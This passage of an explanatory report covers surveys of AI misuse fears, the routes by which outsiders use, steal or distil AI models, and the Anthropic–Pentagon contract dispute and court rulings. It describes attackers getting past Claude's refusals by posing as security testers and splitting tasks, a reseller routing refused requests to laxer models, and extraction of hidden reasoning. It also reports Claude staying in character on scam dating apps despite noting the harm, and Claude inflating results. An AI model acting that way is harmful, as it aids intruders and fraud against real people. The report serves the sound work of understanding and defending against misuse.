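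A survey that lists dangers can suggest some that respondents hadn't considered, and it leaves out any that its compilers missed. Clearer Thinking's 16 worries include nothing on cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports what Americans expect AI to do to 13 areas of life over the next ten years, and none of the 13 is crime, terrorism or war. Personal privacy and data security had the worst result, with 69% expecting harm and 6% expecting benefit. This doesn't show whether Americans fear for their privacy more than they fear an attack, because the survey gave them no way to mention one.

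A single word in a survey question can affect the results more than the question's format. Job loss ranked first in Anthropic's survey, at 64%, but fifth in Civiqs's, at 9%, partly because Civiqs asked what makes AI *unsafe*, and few people would call unemployment a safety problem.

Wording probably also explains much of a larger contradiction. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while only 27% in Anthropic's survey worried about a rogue AI destroying civilisation. Quinnipiac asked whether AI systems "could potentially" threaten survival, which is easy to agree with, and didn't specify that the AI would be acting on its own, so someone who fears an engineered plague could say yes. The polls were also about ten months apart, and Quinnipiac's followed a series of public warnings about rogue AI agents, so some of the difference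 may be a real rise in fear.

### What AI researchers worry about

AI researchers' main worries about the technology are much the same as the public's. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey of people who had written papers on AI. The survey team emailed 99,516 of them in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses from 92 countries. Of the 3,718 people who answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 10.6% wrote about malicious use, more than about any other subject. Misinformation was the worry for 8.8%, jobs for 7.1%, and existential risk, the danger of catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, for 3.4%.

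Another 9.9% worried about what the researchers called misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use, such as a doctor relying on a model that is bad at diagnosis. In practice, this is hard to separate from malicious use. O'Donovan and colleagues illustrate the category with an answer about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds much like malicious use. Karanam, the survey's main coder, read the thousands of answers and reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that they were hard to sort because few people described who would misuse AI or how. The share worried about deliberate harm is therefore probably somewhat higher than 10.6%.

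The low figure for existential risk needs similar care. O'Donovan and colleagues present it as a corrective to the attention that speculative dangers receive, but they counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "advanced AI" (2.0%) separately. An answer about losing control of a superintelligent system could have been counted in any of the three categories. Together they come to at most 9.4%, and probably less, since one answer could count in up to three categories. Malicious use still exceeds this combined figure, but by much less than the headline comparison suggests.

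O'Donovan and colleagues also gave the researchers a list of negative effects from a 2023 survey of the British public. Both groups chose disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime as their top three. But 87% of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Since people who understand the technology and mostly approve of it also chose cybercrime, it would be a mistake to attribute the public's fear of it to ignorance or a general dislike of AI.

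The researchers' agreement is weaker evidence of how likely the harm is. Only about 5% of those invited completed the survey, and 77% of the final sample worked in universities or research organisations. An expert on image recognition has no special knowledge of whether OpenAI could keep a foreign spy out of its network. The answers also date from mid-2024, when models were much less capable of cyberattacks than they are now.

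### Whom people expect to do the harm

Americans most clearly expect attacks from foreign governments. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) describes a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank. Nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, and 43% thought it very likely. MacKenzie reports in *Poll* that 76% of registered voters expected foreign actors to use AI to harm the country. Morning Consult ran that poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI rules.

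These two polls measure what people expect, not how much they worry. States already use computers to spy on and sabotage each other, so a person needn't be very pessimistic to expect them to add AI at some point in the next twenty years. Americans also don't assume that the attackers will gain the advantage. Gallup found them almost evenly divided over whether advances in AI would make national security risks better (37%) or worse (41%), which is consistent with the hope in Navigator's poll that AI will catch intruders.

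Criminals come up more in questions about everyday danger. People who wrote to Civiqs about malicious use mentioned scammers, hackers and thieves, and scams came second of the 16 worries in Clearer Thinking's study. This is the kind of misuse respondents are most likely to have experienced or heard about from a relative. Navigator's phrase "bad actors" is less informative, because one respondent may picture a teenage hacker and another the Russian intelligence services. Terrorists appear by name only in Anthropic's list, where fewer than half of Americans worried about them.

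It is harder to say how many people fear their own government. Authoritarian control came third in Clearer Thinking's survey, but its definition covered both "regimes" and "powerful entities", and its longer description used an example from China. An American could have rated it 4 while thinking of the Chinese government, the American government or an employer that reads its staff's messages. Surveillance in Anthropic's list could likewise mean monitoring by the police or advertisers. Some of Civiqs's respondents worried about governments and political groups producing propaganda, but they may not have meant the American government.

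None of these pollsters asked people whether they most feared criminals, terrorists, foreign states or their own government. The answer would matter to a developer trying to win trust, because different fears call for different safeguards. Someone who fears scammers wants the company to watch its customers closely, while someone who fears foreign spies wants it to secure the model weights. Neither measure protects against a government that can order the company to hand over access, and close monitoring of customers would give such a government more data to demand.

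### Whether developers can stop it

Pollsters have paid much less attention to whether developers can keep their systems from people who would misuse them. YouGov came closest to asking this directly in September, when it asked Britons whether AI companies can control their models and prevent data theft. But that question combines two abilities, so a respondent with no confidence may expect thieves to get past the company's safeguards or the model to misbehave on its own. It also leaves out terrorists, foreign armies and theft of the model itself. None of the American surveys compared above includes an equivalent question.

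AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely American voters by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which campaigns for stronger oversight of AI. In the poll, 62% wanted the federal government to write safety standards for AI companies and judge whether the companies met them, while 24% wanted the companies to do both themselves. In another question, 69% preferred that the government review advanced models for dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and 19% preferred that it concentrate on helping companies develop AI quickly.

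People could give these answers and still think the companies are competent. AIPI introduced the question about standards with the argument that AI companies understand the technology best, and a respondent could accept that and still choose the government. Similarly, people who want restaurant kitchens inspected may trust that chefs know how to wash their hands but doubt that they will when the kitchen is busy and nobody is looking.

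Some of Civiqs's respondents did connect the companies with the danger. Among the 12% who wrote about lack of control and regulation, some thought companies were chasing profit too fast to put proper safety features in place. That is much closer to Tom's view of AI companies than to Maya's, because it blames the developer's motives. It is hard to find anyone in this material who thinks a sincere developer would still lose to a determined intruder, but quite possibly nobody has asked about this.

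### Low trust and high fear in the same survey

A survey that finds low trust in developers and widespread fear of misuse doesn't show that the same people hold both views. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 52% were more concerned about humans using AI for harm than about autonomous agents. Because these figures add up to 126%, at least 26% of Americans must hold both views, and as many as 52% could. If the views were unrelated, the overlap would be about 38% (74% of 52%). Quinnipiac's totals are also consistent with a smaller overlap, which would mean that people who fear misuse are less likely than others to distrust the companies.

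MITRE (2023), a non-profit research organisation, reported a Harris poll in which 48% of Americans believed AI was safe and secure and 78% were concerned that someone could use it with malicious intent. These figures add up to 126%, so at least 26% must have held both views. The views are compatible, since a person can think an AI system is well made and still worry about who uses it.

Even if a poll found that people who distrust AI companies also tend to fear misuse by outsiders, one needn't have caused the other. In Clearer Thinking's study, people who worried more about any one of the 16 dangers tended to worry more about all the others. The average correlation was 0.48, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Some people are more uneasy about AI in general than others. An uneasy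 person might tell a pollster that AI companies are untrustworthy and that terrorists will use AI, without thinking that the terrorists would get it from those companies.

Many people also know too little about the developers to blame them in particular. In Navigator's October poll, 83% of Americans were unfamiliar with Anthropic's Dario Amodei and 65% with OpenAI's Sam Altman. Someone who has never heard of either man can still fear a scam call that imitates a grandchild's voice. The criminals behind such a call may well be using an open-weight model they downloaded legally, in which case no developer failed to keep them out.

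Zhang and Dafoe's early survey, published by GovAI (2019), covered both misuse, such as AI-enhanced cyberattacks and surveillance, and trust in the organisations that might build AI. A new survey could add a question on whether a named developer could stop criminals or a foreign state from using or stealing its best model, and report how the answers vary with trust. Better still, the pollster could tell a random half of respondents that professional hackers had spent months trying to steal that developer's model weights and had failed. If that half trusted the developer much more than the other half did, much of the distrust must have come from fear of intruders. If the difference were small, most people probably distrust the company for some other reason, and better security alone wouldn't earn their trust.

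## How outsiders use, steal or copy AI models

Many of the outsiders who have misused AI models never needed to steal weights, so hiring hackers to test how well a developer guards its weights would not cover those cases. Some opened accounts or used other people's. Others trained their own models on a stronger model's answers, and anyone can download weights that a developer publishes. The developer's chance of cutting off access later depends on whether the outsider has an account, a model trained on those answers, or the weights themselves.

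### Misuse through an account

Customers of a closed developer never get a copy of the model, so all the developer's safeguards apply to them and the developer can close their accounts. Capable attackers have still got past these safeguards for days or weeks at a time.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

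The attackers got around Claude's refusals mainly by lying. They claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences, and split the attack into small jobs that each looked legitimate on its own. Claude then did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Claude also exaggerated and made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check everything it told them.

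The refusals had not stopped the attackers, but their sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's monitoring. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them. The bans cut off the attackers' access to Claude, but only after they had copied data. Anthropic also found signs that the attackers had already handed their access to victims' networks to other teams.

Nearly everything the public knows about this campaign comes from Anthropic, which can see only what people do with Claude. Outsiders can't check how Anthropic identified the group. The report was embarrassing to publish, which makes it more believable, but it also advertised how capable Claude is and how closely Anthropic watches its customers.

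A year later the attackers were more varied. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's AI agents rewrote its hacking tools whenever security software recognised them. In another, criminals broke into companies and stole the digital keys those companies used to pay for AI. They then used one of the keys, which belonged to a legitimate customer, to attack further victims for about three weeks.

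Some misuse is very hard to detect from any single conversation. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 real people. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play. In a few of those that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

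OpenAI's recent cases mostly involve propaganda. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a fake think tank that seems to have reached few people. In October, OpenAI banned accounts behind two more campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian campaign had set up a fake research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that local employees produced much of what the centre published, apparently without knowing who they were working for. ChatGPT helped with fake leaked documents, but the operation relied just as much on traditional forms of deception.

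It is hard to tell from such cases how common misuse is. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of them, or about 560 accounts, used AI to build malware and other attack tools. The study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, and nobody can say how many it missed. A rise in bans could mean either more misuse or better detection.

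Closing accounts also has limited effect. In May 2026, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. It came through a platform that resold AI access to scientists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic banned the accounts involved, but the platform's operator was back within days and changed the software to send requests Claude would refuse to other companies' models with looser safeguards. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant any harm, but people who do could use the same kind of service, and a developer can't make its competitors refuse their requests.

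### How much help a model gives

Fears about AI and biological weapons depend on whether a model can help someone make a weapon they couldn't have made alone. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this kind of help in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet. The rest could also use the best models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The trial therefore can't show how well those safeguards work.

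Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), although chance could explain that gap. The AI group also tended to get further through the individual steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The difference in the core tasks wasn't statistically significant, but so few people finished them that the trial would probably have missed a real one. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. When they pooled all five tasks, their best estimate was that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced people's chances or more than doubled them. The trial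 does make it unlikely that chatbots of that period could give beginners the skills of a virologist.

The trial is weaker evidence about people with training, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. The participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents AI developers, was one of the funders and had a representative on the trial's advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

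The models have improved a great deal since then. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treats the model as having reached its threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. This rating is a precaution about what a newer model might make possible, so it doesn't contradict the trial, which recorded what novices did with older models. In its misuse report, Anthropic says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models.

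Anthropic has responded by offering its strongest model in two forms. Claude Fable is on general sale with strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos has fewer restrictions and is available only to approved organisations. Those that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply. The first pair came out in June 2026. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes those two models as identical apart from the limits on Fable. The newest pair, version 5.2, followed on 9 November.

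The early record is good but short. Apart from one case of copying, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos in the period its report covers. However, Fable had been on sale for less than three months of that period, and the finding covers only misuse that Anthropic detected. Better evidence comes from what people did when the safeguards stopped them. Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, gave up, and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker. A researcher planning risky work on bird flu ended up using two of Anthropic's weakest models because the filters on the stronger ones blocked such requests. In both cases the safeguards pushed users towards other models, which helps only as long as those models are less capable.

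Strong filters also block honest scientists. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company has since substantially reduced false alarms from Fable 5's biology safeguards. It is harder to stop filters from letting dangerous requests through. In two cases in Anthropic's misuse report, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins that could become either medicines or weapons, and the filter let most of the work through by design. Anthropic concludes that a filter can't determine a scientist's intentions, so the company can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted. Vetting reduces the risk of misuse, but a dishonest employee of an approved organisation, or a criminal with that employee's password, would face fewer restrictions than an ordinary customer.

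### Theft of the weights

A thief who copies the weights has the whole model and needs no account. The main attempt to work out what it would take to prevent this is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company that one of the co-authors runs, counts 38 distinct ways of getting at the weights. The report defines five security levels according to the attacker each should be able to stop:

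- **Level 1:** amateurs.
- **Level 2:** professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once.
- **Level 3:** organised crime groups and insiders.
- **Level 4:** routine operations by the most capable states.
- **Level 5:** the same states when the theft is one of their top priorities.

A company can't reach the higher security levels with better software alone, because an employee may already have the access a hacker wants. Developers therefore try to limit how many people and machines can reach the model's weights. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that researchers' laptops sometimes still hold weights, although the speaker expects developers to increasingly confine the weights to data centres.

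The large size of a model's weights makes them harder to steal. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it announced limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. For example, if the weights took up two terabytes and the limit were one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy them out, and might well be noticed before then. The limit doesn't help if the thief can switch it off or carry the weights out on a disk.

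In 2026, engineers were still working out what the top security level requires. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the first revision of a standard for data centres that could plausibly withstand the world's most capable state attackers. Having a standard doesn't mean any developer meets it. A company that claims good security may mean security against criminals, while a worried member of the public may be thinking of the Chinese or American intelligence services. Protection against criminals can be three levels below what is needed against those services.

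Securing the weights also leaves much of what a rival would want unprotected. A later RAND report covers the techniques and design knowledge behind advanced models, which exist in documents, code, messages and people's heads. An employee who changes jobs legally takes some of this knowledge along, and a spy may find it easier to obtain than a file of several terabytes.

The weights of at least two AI models have leaked. In March 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee at one of its early customers had leaked one of its models. Meta and Mistral had already given copies to other people, so neither leak required a break-in at the developer. This is a reason to be careful about storing a developer's weights on someone else's computers.

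The number of known AI model thefts is a poor guide to the real number. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. If it does notice, it may not tell anyone, because the news would alarm its customers and investors. The developer can't switch off a stolen copy. It can change its passwords, sue the thief if it can find them, and release a better model that makes the stolen one less valuable.

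### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training a "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher". An engineer sends the teacher a very large number of questions, saves the replies, and trains the student to give similar ones. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The student never receives the teacher's weights and may not match the teacher on everything, but it learns much faster than it would from scratch. Developers object when a competitor secretly distils their models, usually through fake accounts and against their terms of use.

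The most useful replies include the teacher's reasoning, the working it writes out before it answers. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment on programming and defensive security in which students trained on the exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries of it. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore hide the full reasoning from customers, and their rivals try to extract it. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, the people behind one such campaign manipulated their exchanges with the model until it repeated what it was supposed to keep hidden, without breaking any encryption or getting into any database.

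Anthropic attributes campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese companies. It counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba and over 23 million by Moonshot AI between May and July 2026, and over 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days of July. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's average of around 250,000.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and trained on the responses. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One came from a person who Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese army, and who asked whether a man on surveillance footage was behaving abnormally. This person probably didn't know they were using an American model.

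The American government made its own accusation in September 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but say these companies have used it covertly and on an enormous scale since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also say distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy.

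China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless the next day and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Li (2026) report the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones. They also complain that the advisory offered no evidence. The ministry's argument mostly defends distillation in general and doesn't address the fake accounts and stolen payment cards that Anthropic describes, which would be fraud whatever the accounts were for.

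The complaint about evidence is fairer. The advisory lists models and companies but doesn't show how the agencies know who did what, and some of the entries are odd. It includes GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 came out that August. The agencies may mean later versions, though they don't specify any. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, though OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to use.

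Five of the six companies also appear in Anthropic's report. This overlap may not be independent confirmation, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities and the agencies may have relied on them. OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of the campaign against its models, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) points out that OpenAI gave no hard evidence either. Still, Anthropic's report is detailed enough, including dates and the number of accounts, that large-scale copying very probably took place. How much the copying contributed to any particular Chinese model is much less certain.

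Defences have improved quickly. In OpenAI's internal tests, the success rate of attempts to extract hidden reasoning fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. But OpenAI designed those tests, and attackers will look for methods it hasn't thought of. O’Shei objects to hiding the reasoning because it often gives the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong, so customers who can't see it may notice too late. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. That could work, but a developer that suspected the wrong customer would secretly give worse answers to an honest one, which seems likely to damage trust.

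Banning the accounts stops further copying, at least until the copier finds new ones. When Anthropic shut down one set of almost 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. The copier also keeps the answers it has already collected and any model trained on them. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to such a model, and several of the accused companies publish their models' weights.

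### Weights that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can copy the model without stealing it. The developer can test the model first and decide not to release it, but can't take the weights back once they are public. The time between a closed model's release and the release of an equally capable open-weight model is therefore a rough measure of how long the closed developer's safeguards can keep an ability from people who would misuse it.

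The best open-weight models are now about three months behind closed models in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

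The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing by a day each day until somebody publishes a better model. Raschka leaves out models that developers haven't released, so the gap to the best model in existence is probably larger. Epoch AI's four-month average comes from a different index.

The gap is wider for at least one dangerous skill, cybersecurity. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in it, about twice Raschka's figure. Stronger safeguards on closed models may explain part of this, since Zhipu found Fable's hacking skills too hard to copy, but open-weight developers may also have put less effort into cybersecurity.

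Even a developer that satisfied Maya completely, by keeping its weights safe from any spy and resisting pressure from any government, could delay most outsiders by only these few months. A thief who stole the best model on sale would likewise gain only a few months over someone who waited for an open-weight model to match it. Theft matters more for the stronger models that developers keep to themselves, and for skills in which open-weight models are further behind.

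There are good reasons to publish weights anyway. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. No company can cut them off or raise the price. For the same reason, nobody can take an open-weight model away from a criminal. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would still have left Moonshot free to publish in China.

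### The four routes compared

| Route | What the outsider gets | Main defence | What the record shows | Can the developer cut off access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An account | Answers, within the safeguards | Refusals, filters, monitoring, vetting of customers | Repeated misuse by states and criminals, which developers often caught late | Yes, but people return under new names or go to another model |
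| Theft of weights | The whole model | Limits on who and what can reach the weights | Public leaks in 2023 and 2024 through people with authorised copies; undetected thefts are possible | No |
| Distillation | Some of the model's abilities, in a model without its safeguards | Hidden reasoning, bans on fake accounts | Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges by one company in three months | Only to further answers |
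| Published weights | The whole model | Testing before release, or not releasing | The best were about three months behind in December 2026 | No |

The public's views on these routes are less clear than its fear of misuse. In AIPI's poll, most voters preferred government reviews of advanced models. Such reviews could catch a model that gives customers dangerous help and, if done early enough, stop a developer from publishing dangerous weights. But they wouldn't test how well a company guards the weights it keeps, or prevent a competitor from training on the model's answers.

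## When a government demands access to a developer's AI

A government that wants access to a developer's AI can ask openly instead of opening fake accounts or stealing the weights. If the developer refuses, the government can use contracts, laws and penalties. The best-documented case began as a dispute over one clause in a contract between Anthropic and the United States Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

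### From a contract clause to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had loosened its usual rules to let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision. The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

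The two prohibitions were written rules that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. It couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, and it couldn't alter the model or shut it down once it was running on military systems. If an officer had broken the rules, Anthropic might never have found out.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a new clause that would let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put such wording in every contract for AI services. Meanwhile, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

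Amodei defended the proposals mainly on technical grounds. In an email of 15 January he told Michael that they were based on Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and where they fail, and that he wasn't second-guessing the military's expertise. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill people without supervision. His objection to mass surveillance was also legal, because he believed AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address. The emails became public in the summer. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, reads them as a fight over who sets the limits on military AI, since Anthropic had never objected to supplying the Pentagon as such.

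The talks soured when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which press reports identified as the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential. Amodei publicly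 refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### The label and OpenAI's agreement

On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those that depended on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

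Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but no deal followed. In April the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, and the press reported that the National Security Agency was starting to deploy it. Officials wanted the company's newest model for some of their most sensitive work, which makes it hard to believe that they sincerely feared sabotage by the company.

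Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. Hegseth had told Amodei on 24 February that he had many other vendors to choose from. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". That is an angry competitor's opinion, and Lin's order doesn't set out OpenAI's terms, so we can't tell from it whether OpenAI obtained real limits. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic.

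### How the two court rulings fit together

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. A federal court in California could hear the case under section 3252, an older law on national security systems. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, could review an exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both laws use the phrase "supply chain risk" but define it differently.

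On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the section 3252 label. On 8 April the appeals court refused to pause the exclusion under the 2018 law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. The judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the danger of a court managing the military's AI suppliers during a war.

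Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She read it as aimed at covert acts such as hidden malicious code, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, in breach of the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and had given the company no chance to respond first. The government's lawyers conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

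The appeals court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a site that covers AI disputes, quotes the opinion at length. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, and the majority held that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic pointed out that it had no remote off switch. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using the same version for ever.

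| | Lin's ruling, 27 August | Appeals court ruling, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Does it require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon retaliate for speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Outcome | Label and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain lawful |

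The rulings are compatible as readings of two different laws, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition. They are harder to reconcile on the government's motive. Lin considered posts in which Trump and Hegseth wrote of a "woke company" and "arrogance", along with bans that extended far beyond the military. The appeals court considered only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which is easier to explain as an ordinary reaction to a failed negotiation. Even so, the same officials acted in the same week over the same dispute, and Lin found that the contract refusal alone would not have led to the measures she struck down.

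Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in the appeals court, thought that "manipulate", listed beside "sabotage", must mean something deceptive, and that Congress never meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. On the words alone, her reading seems at least as natural as the majority's. But Congress wrote "any person" in the newer law where the older one has "an adversary", which suggests that it wanted the newer law to apply more broadly.

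In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but the bans covering other agencies and private business have no legal force. That is how Michael could insist in early September that the supply chain risk label still stood after Lin had struck it down, as the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reports.

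Neither ruling is likely to be final. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are limited evidence for that prediction.

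### Who should decide how the military uses AI

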